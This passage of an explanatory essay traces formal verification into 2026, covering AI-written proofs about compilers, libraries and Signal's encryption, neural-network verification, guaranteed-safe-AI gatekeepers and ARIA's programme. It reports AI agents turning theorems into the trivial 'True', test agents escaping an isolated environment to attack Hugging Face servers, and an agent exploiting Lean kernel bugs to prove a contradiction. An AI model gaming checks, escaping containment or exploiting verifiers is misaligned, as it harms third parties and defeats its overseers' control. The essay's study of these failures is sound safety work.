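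The length is partly due to proving things about the finished machine code, which meant they didn't have to trust a compiler. Their model of the computer has eight processor cores running at the same time, a disk, and power failures that can happen at any moment. The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the only possible responses are "hello world" and certain error messages. After a power failure, the system must restart with its saved files intact.

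The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor, which is part of the trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and were closely involved in writing the specifications for its layers. They didn't have to read the proofs, but their instructions to the AI agents were about three times as long as their paper.

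Wang and colleagues used AI agents to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed the work for about six weeks and sent 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction. The agents first translated the definitions and theorems, then rebuilt 4,908 proofs.

Between these stages, other agents compared the translated theorems with the originals and found that 1,091 had become the single word "True". Lean had reported no error, since "True" is a valid statement and easy to prove. If the comparison had come later, the project could have ended up with many accepted proofs unrelated to compilers. No theorem establishes that the finished Lean version matches the original, so Wang and colleagues also compiled more than 18,000 programs with both versions and found no difference at any of the nine stages they compared.

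They then gave an OpenAI model 24 hours to improve the new compiler. Programs compiled with the improved version took 11.7% less time to run on average, and the correctness theorem still held. Along the way the model produced 106 variants of the compiler with complete proofs. De Millo and colleagues' objection that programs change too often for proofs to keep up is much weaker if a machine can repair the proof after every change.

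### Tests turned into theorems

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which programmers use as parts of larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives a defensive reason for the work: AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so the usual protections are no longer enough.

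The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by "fuzzing", or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For each test, somebody has already written a small program that passes the input to one part of the library. Anthropic and Theorem used these test programs as specifications, and wanted to prove that the libraries would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Fuzzing can test only some of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

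Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, failed internal check or misuse of memory. The work took a few weeks. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and wrote fixes for them. It didn't find proofs for some of the tests, and Anthropic published the specifications for those too.

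Published figures for the length of the proofs differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion in passing. The lower figure is safer because it comes from a report on the project itself. The two figures may also count different things.

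The guarantee holds only when each program runs by itself, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, a more complicated version of the standard C library. A proof about the RISC-V version doesn't carry over to those systems, because the compiler output and library code are different.

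The security company Zellic has begun to work on this gap with V12, another company. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. One difficulty is that glibc does a lot of work before the program proper begins. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the processor they chose, compared with 14 in the simpler library on RISC-V. The theorem assumes that exact processor model and allows the program to crash during startup.

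### Signal's encryption

Fuzzing looks for crashes, but a messaging program can run smoothly and still reveal its users' messages. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a group of AI agents that it had used on the encryption of the messaging service Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs of several security properties:

- **Handshake secrecy.** An eavesdropper can't learn the keys that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
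- **Authentication.** Each person is really communicating with the other.
- **Forward secrecy.** Somebody who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** After such a theft, the conversation can become secure again.

Cryptographers had long proved properties like these about protocols, the rules for which messages to send and how to encrypt them. But a programmer can make a mistake when writing the code for a good protocol. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect such guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. They reasoned about machine code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

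One agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. This prevents an agent from replacing a difficult theorem with "True". The proofs have about 6.5 million lines, though the summary of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says only "more than three million". People still have to trust the specifications and descriptions of the processor on which the proofs rest, which have about 26,000 lines.

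Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the proofs took four weeks. As a test, DeepMind put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is evidence that the specifications exclude at least some real mistakes, which a proof about the correct code can't show by itself. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and people already knew about both.

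DeepMind's proofs concern a small program that uses Signal's encryption library to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. They don't cover all of the library, let alone the whole Signal app.

### What "formally verified" covers

Three days after DeepMind's announcement, Alperen Keles, who writes about software testing, argued that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software". In his view one can only verify particular properties of a program, and one should always name them. The projects above show how much the properties vary:

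| Software | Subject of the theorem | A failure it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Translation from C to assembly code | The C program has a bug, and so does the assembly code. |
| xv6 | What may appear on the screen | Nothing appears on the screen. |
| 123 libraries | Crashes and misuse of memory | A library reads a file incorrectly but doesn't crash. |
| Signal's test program | Security of messages between two people | A bug in group chats reveals a message. |

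The xv6 theorem has the same gap as McCarthy's rule for landings. To address it, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 and checked that it prints something.

An impressive-looking equation can also leave much of a program's behaviour unspecified. The blog kirancodes.me discusses a Lean program for compressing files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This rules out many bugs, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

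Keles argues that a person can easily confirm a bug found by a test, but a proof is harder to trust. It makes a claim about every possible run, so a single mistake in the specification, the model of the machine or the checker can undermine the whole proof, and those parts are hard to check. He thinks CompCert and seL4 earned their reputation partly because other specialists reviewed them and built on them for years, and even then people found bugs. He estimates that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and no community of reviewers can keep up with that.

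He also doubts that every part of a program has a correct specification. A database has fairly clear rules, but the right layout for a screen depends on what users like. One could prove that a button is at least a centimetre wide, but not that people will find it.

The main reply is that the trusted parts are much smaller than the proofs and can be reused. Leip argues that a checker and a model of a processor need to be built only once, after which each new program needs only its own specification. Finding a mistake in the shared model also helps everyone who relies on it, as when Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the description of RISC-V. Tolmach and Klaus, writing six weeks before Keles, called a similar backlash "half right". They accept that a proof about a model nobody has checked shows little about the program, but consider this an engineering problem with known remedies, such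 as deriving the model from the code by a fixed, verified translation instead of asking an AI to write it, or running the model and the code on the same inputs and comparing the results.

This reply is convincing for processors and compilers, but less so for specifications, which differ for each program. The trusted part of DeepMind's work has 26,000 lines, and De Millo and colleagues had thought nobody would read a proof of 20,000. People have a better reason to read the 26,000, because everything else depends on them, but someone still has to read them. The studies of 2011 and 2017 also count against the more pessimistic part of Keles's argument. The proved code was still more reliable than anything comparable, so mistakes in the trusted base did not make those proofs worthless. Keles himself is optimistic about verification, and he credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating their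 assumptions.

On the wording, Keles is simply right, as the dispute over VIPER had already shown.

### McCarthy's proposal after 65 years

The technical part of McCarthy's 1961 proposal has succeeded, and in one respect has gone further than he planned. He expected programmers to supply the reasons, but a machine can now often write the whole proof, even for a program written with no thought of proving anything about it. His belief that the reasons behind ordinary code are "never deep" has held up rather well. The new proofs are enormous, but much of their length is tedious detail that a person would struggle to get through.

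The work on the 123 libraries is close to what McCarthy had in mind. It turned existing tests into theorems and used the kind of partial specification he had recommended to NASA in 1970, including a ban on misusing memory.

Debugging has not disappeared. Most software still has no proof, and customers buy it anyway, though McCarthy had hoped they would refuse. Even people who verify programs continue to test, but they now test whether a translation is faithful, whether a specification excludes known bugs, or whether a system proved safe does anything at all. McCarthy had suggested redundant specifications for some of these checks, but he didn't foresee how much of the remaining work they would make up.

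All of these theorems are also illocutionary, or close to it, because they are about what happens inside a computer. Nobody has proved the corresponding claims about pilots or patients. The theorems also don't cover the AI systems that wrote the proofs. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are reliable because Rocq checked them, and they would be just as reliable if Claude had been trying to deceive its users. But for most of what people ask an AI to do, there is no theorem to check its answer against.

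## 2016 to 2026: guarantees for systems that learn

Programmers can state what a compiler should do and have reasons for writing it the way they did, but neither is true of a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Some researchers have responded by proving limited facts about the networks themselves. Others want to prove that a larger system stays safe even if nobody understands the network inside it.

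### Rules that nobody wrote

A neural network is a long formula. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. In a very common design, the neuron passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A computer sets the weights during training by adjusting them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

The finished formula is as exact as any other program, so one can prove things about it, but the proof has to start from the numbers alone.

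The specification is missing too. Two clauses were enough to specify the program that returns the larger of two numbers. To specify "recognises a pedestrian", somebody would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, half hidden by parked cars or wearing carnival costumes at dusk. Engineers train a network for this job because they have many examples of pedestrians but no such definition.

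Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take one photograph that the network labels correctly, and try to prove that every picture differing from it by at most a small amount at each pixel gets the same label. This requires only a person's judgement that the photograph shows a pedestrian, not a definition of one. The proof is still useful because a change too small for a person to notice can make a network change its answer, but it covers only that photograph and pictures very close to it.

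### Bounds over a region of inputs

A tiny network shows how such proofs work. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes a = max(0, x − y), another computes b = max(0, y − x), and the output is a + b. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

1. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a is at most 1. The same goes for b, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose.
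2. Split the inputs into two cases. If x ≥ y, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.
3. If x < y, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1. This method, called branch and bound, calculates quick bounds first and splits into cases only where those bounds are too loose. A network with 300 such neurons could have as many as 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90, so a practical tool has to avoid nearly all of them.

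In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a method that puts off splitting for as long as possible. They tested it on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property they checked was that the network never ranks "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

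ACAS Xu suits this method unusually well. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so people can state a sensible requirement in one line. The requirement covers only the network's advice. A requirement that the aircraft miss each other would be perlocutionary, in McCarthy's term, because meeting it would also depend on sensors, engines and the other pilot.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held an annual competition for verification tools since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original checks of ACAS Xu took anything from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per check. The other networks were mostly larger:

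| Network | Weights and other parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable over a range of positions and speeds. |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its range. |
| Estimators of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate changes sensibly when sensor readings change. |
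| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture. |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because changing one pixel of a picture creates a far smaller region to check than changing them all. The vision transformers use the same general design as today's language models, but the team that supplied them made them shallow and narrow so that the tools had a chance of verifying them.

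The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%) in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The competing teams vote on which problems to include, so the 94% may not hold for other things people would like to know about neural networks.

The same report has more informative results for six image classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each test picture. One network labelled 83.5% of small pictures of animals and vehicles correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the tool could also prove that the correct label would survive any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. That network mislabelled about 43% of unaltered pictures, an error rate too high for detecting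 pedestrians, even with proofs.

The tools themselves make mistakes. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. Most of these tools are large programs, and no small kernel checks their proofs, though the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones, so a network can behave slightly differently from the formula in the proof.

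Independent checking will matter more as AI systems write the tools. Two developers created the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 cases without a recorded mistake.

Verifying language is harder still because sentences have no natural equivalent of a small change to a pixel. One set of problems in the competition comes from a European Union rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine when asked. The designers of these problems turned each question into a point in a 30-dimensional space and drew a box around several rewordings of it. The tools had to prove that a small network recognises every point in the box. But someone may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

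For whole language models, the results are weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same prediction for the next word when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. The method multiplies an estimate of its own error by a safety factor of 2, which was chosen because sampling found no mistakes at that value, so the certificate depends partly on testing. The largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2.

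### What an aviation regulator asks for

Aviation authorities have reason to care about this work because manufacturers want to put neural networks in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA asks manufacturers to verify and document that a trained network is stable throughout its intended operating conditions and robust in adverse ones. Formal methods are one way to provide this evidence, but the guidance does not require a proof. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on how such methods could help.

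Collins also supplied the competition's networks for estimating how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties it wants to prove concern small changes to a recorded set of sensor readings. Others require the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. The second type is closer to what EASA asks for, because proofs about small changes to the readings from a thousand recorded flights would still leave most possible flights uncovered.

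### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Even a complete proof about a pedestrian detector would not show that the car stops. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to prove things about outcomes instead. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, as well as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had helped to write the research priorities of 2015. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense has three parts besides the AI itself:

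- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can only verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, whereas people usually care about what happens as a result. McCarthy had drawn this line between illocutionary and perlocutionary specifications in his airport example. The other parts have counterparts in his work too:

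| McCarthy | Guaranteed safe AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms about situations and actions | World model | It can include probabilities, and a machine may learn it from data. |
| A goal, such as being at the airport | Safety specification | It sets limits on harm and leaves the task itself to other instructions. |
| A proof that a plan reaches the goal | Verifier | It may prove only that failure is unlikely. |

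The biggest change is in the machine's role. The Advice Taker was meant to reason in logic itself. In the newer proposal, the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a "gatekeeper" allows only actions that the verifier has approved. This resembles McCarthy and Hayes's "Missouri program", which would act only after somebody showed it a proof.

The proposal also helps with the missing definition of a pedestrian. A specification can use positions and speeds to state that a self-driving car must not hit anybody, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. The proof then needs a premise about how often the detector misses someone, and that rate has to be measured.

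McCarthy and Hayes had doubted that people could assign probabilities to most uncertain events. Dalrymple and colleagues use probabilities where they can. Where they can't, they propose listing every possible outcome and requiring the proof to cover them all. They recommend this particularly for human behaviour. For McCarthy's airport, the model would include the possibilities that each pilot obeys, mishears or ignores an instruction, and the verifier would have to prove the landings safe in every case. This avoids having to predict what pilots will do, but if the list includes a pilot who flies straight at another aircraft, it may be impossible to prove the landings safe.

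Learning the world model from data brings back the original difficulty, because if a neural network predicts what will happen, the proof depends on a premise that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully checked is at level 3, and level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the laws of physics. They suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs that people could inspect.

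### A one per cent guarantee

With probabilities, a proof can cover an unlimited length of time without claiming certainty. Suppose somebody finds a quantity V, calculated from the state of a system, with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- Whatever the current state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.
- V is 0.01 at the start.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.

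The chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most 1%:

1. Stop the clock if the system becomes unsafe, so that V keeps the value it has at that moment. The average of V still never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most 0.01.
2. Let p be the probability that the system has become unsafe by then. V is at least 1 in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so its average is at least p.
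3. Therefore p is at most 0.01. Since this holds for any number of steps, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 1%.

Suppose a drone hovers 2 metres from a wall. Each second it drifts 1 metre closer with probability 1/11 or moves 1 metre away with probability 10/11. Let V = 10^(−d), where d is the distance to the wall in metres, so V is 0.01 at the start and 1 at the wall. Moving a metre closer multiplies V by 10 and moving a metre away divides it by 10, so the average value of V after one second is (1/11) × 10V + (10/11) × V/10 = V. All four conditions hold, so the drone has at most a 1% chance of ever hitting the wall.

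For a real machine, V can be very hard to find, but a computer can search for it and even represent it as a neural network. Checking that V meets the conditions is usually much easier than finding it. As with AI-written proofs, one step searches for a candidate and a separate step checks it.

Now suppose the model leaves out gusts of wind, and in each second there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that throws the drone into the wall. Over 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, the chance of no such gust is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, which is about 37%. There is therefore about a 63% chance that a gust throws the drone into the wall, even though the proof of the 1% bound is still valid. To keep the risk from gusts below 1% over the same period, they would have to be about a hundred times rarer.

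Dalrymple and colleagues offer the same formula as a way to account for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Estimating ε is difficult because it has to include the probability of faults that nobody has thought of, which is McCarthy's qualification problem again.

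### Can anyone model enough of the world?

In a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", Andrew Dickson argued that nobody would obtain strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. He reasoned that proofs are about symbols, which at best describe reality roughly. Many of the most serious threats involve human bodies, minds or societies, which are far too complicated to model in the necessary detail. Even a perfect theory would require measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could collect.

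Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. They also argued that an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models are possible. They added that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

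The last of these replies is right, and it is a good reason to write assumptions down. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can fail a few times, while a defender needs a model that covers every plan. The reply about uncertainty works only for uncertainties that somebody remembered to include.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents based on an unreleased model in an isolated environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents broke out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that the agents escaped through a service for downloading software packages. The people who tested the environment had treated the service as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could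 also make it send requests to other machines. Nobody had proved the environment safe, and even a flawless proof based on the testers' description of the service would not have prevented the escape.

A partial remedy is to check the assumptions while the system runs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the road still matches the world model. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system that relies on fewer assumptions takes over. This helps with problems that a monitor can detect in time, such as heavy fog, but not with the gust, which would throw the drone into the wall before a backup could take over.

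Another remedy is to choose easier goals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably admit only users with the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These goals are realistic because people can specify what the machine must refuse. Deciding whether an unlisted DNA sequence is dangerous would again require a model of biology.

Dickson's argument is therefore strongest against a guarantee that a general-purpose AI will never harm anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a specification for "never gives harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A substitute that is easier to measure may stop matching actual harm once a capable AI optimises for it. The argument is much weaker against guarantees for a particular machine in a controlled setting, such as those engineers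 already produce for some aircraft controllers.

### Safe programs that a gatekeeper must turn away

Several papers from 2026 argue that verification has limits even when the world model is perfect. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. A program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden action. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

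Pérez-Acle proves that every such gatekeeper that makes no mistakes must reject some safe programs. His proof uses a program that searches for evidence that the gatekeeper would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper's approval would be wrong. A gatekeeper that makes no mistakes therefore never approves the program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code.

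A time limit doesn't help much. If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle shows that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that approves every safe program and no unsafe one. A gatekeeper can still avoid approving any unsafe program by refusing whenever it is in doubt. Pérez-Acle says so, and adds that the gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Refusing safe programs makes the system less useful, which is serious mainly where refusing to act is itself dangerous, as in a hospital. Difficult cases also seem to be rare unless somebody constructs them. Among 2.2 million random programs,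 watching the first 128 steps was enough to catch every program known to be unsafe, although an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper would not write random programs.

Theorems of this kind still allow a proof about a particular program, so Kang and Kim recommend designing a system from the start so that somebody can prove it safe. They also list what can still go wrong after a proof. Most of their list appears in McCarthy's from 1989, but their example of a faulty checker is new. In 2026 the developers of Lean fixed several errors in its kernel that could have let it accept false proofs. AI systems had helped to find the errors, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two different "proofs" of a contradiction. McCarthy had thought such a bug unlikely. That was fair for accidental errors, but an AI can now search for one on purpose, which makes a second, independent checker more valuable.

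Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes the stronger claim that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above a certain Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so random noise has high complexity. Hasan's theorem, however, shows only that a verifier can't prove the combined statement "this behaviour is safe and its complexity is greater than n" once n is large enough. The obstacle is the part about complexity, which Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s can't be proved for large n. Suppose a car must drive below 30 kilometres an hour, and the record of its behaviour contains a speed of 20 and a gigabyte of camera noise. The record is extremely complex, but checking that the car obeyed the rule takes one step.

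Hasan's remedy is to attach a separate certificate to each action. This would not escape the limit he claims, because a fixed program still has to check the certificates, but it is a sensible idea for other reasons. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes how an AI agent could prove that it followed a rule before, for instance, it pays an invoice. His method turns the rule into an arithmetical expression that equals 0 exactly when the agent has followed it:

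- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of the expressions for P and Q.
- "P or Q" becomes their product.

Suppose an invoice must match the order, and either manager 1 or manager 2 must have signed it. The expression is (invoice − order)² + (signer − 1)² × (signer − 2)². If both amounts are £500 and manager 2 signed, the result is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the payment may go ahead. If the invoice is for £510 instead, the result is 100 and the payment is blocked. The agent can then use cryptographic methods to prove that the result is 0 without revealing the amounts.

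Such a certificate covers one action, so nobody has to predict everything the agent might do. Gabbay notes that the certificate doesn't show the rule was the right one. It also can't show that the goods on the invoice ever arrived.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a British government programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in 2024 with David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, as director. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59m. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models and proofs, AI systems trained to use those tools, and demonstrations in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

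In November 2025 the agency dropped the second part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, so he had expected to reject every team that applied. ARIA later also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications, and Nora Ammann took over as director while Dalrymple became an adviser.

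In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis dated May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA had put the £18m set aside for training AI systems towards the tools instead. She judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA also invited teams to attack the verified software, much as DARPA had done with its helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that DARPA programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

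The change makes sense given how quickly AI systems learned to write proofs. It also means the programme has started with theorems about what happens inside a computer, which people already know how to prove. A verified firewall can protect a power station from an AI that attacks over the network, but it does not restrain an AI that operators have put in charge of the station, which was closer to the gatekeeper's original purpose. Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems, including those with neural networks, as the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
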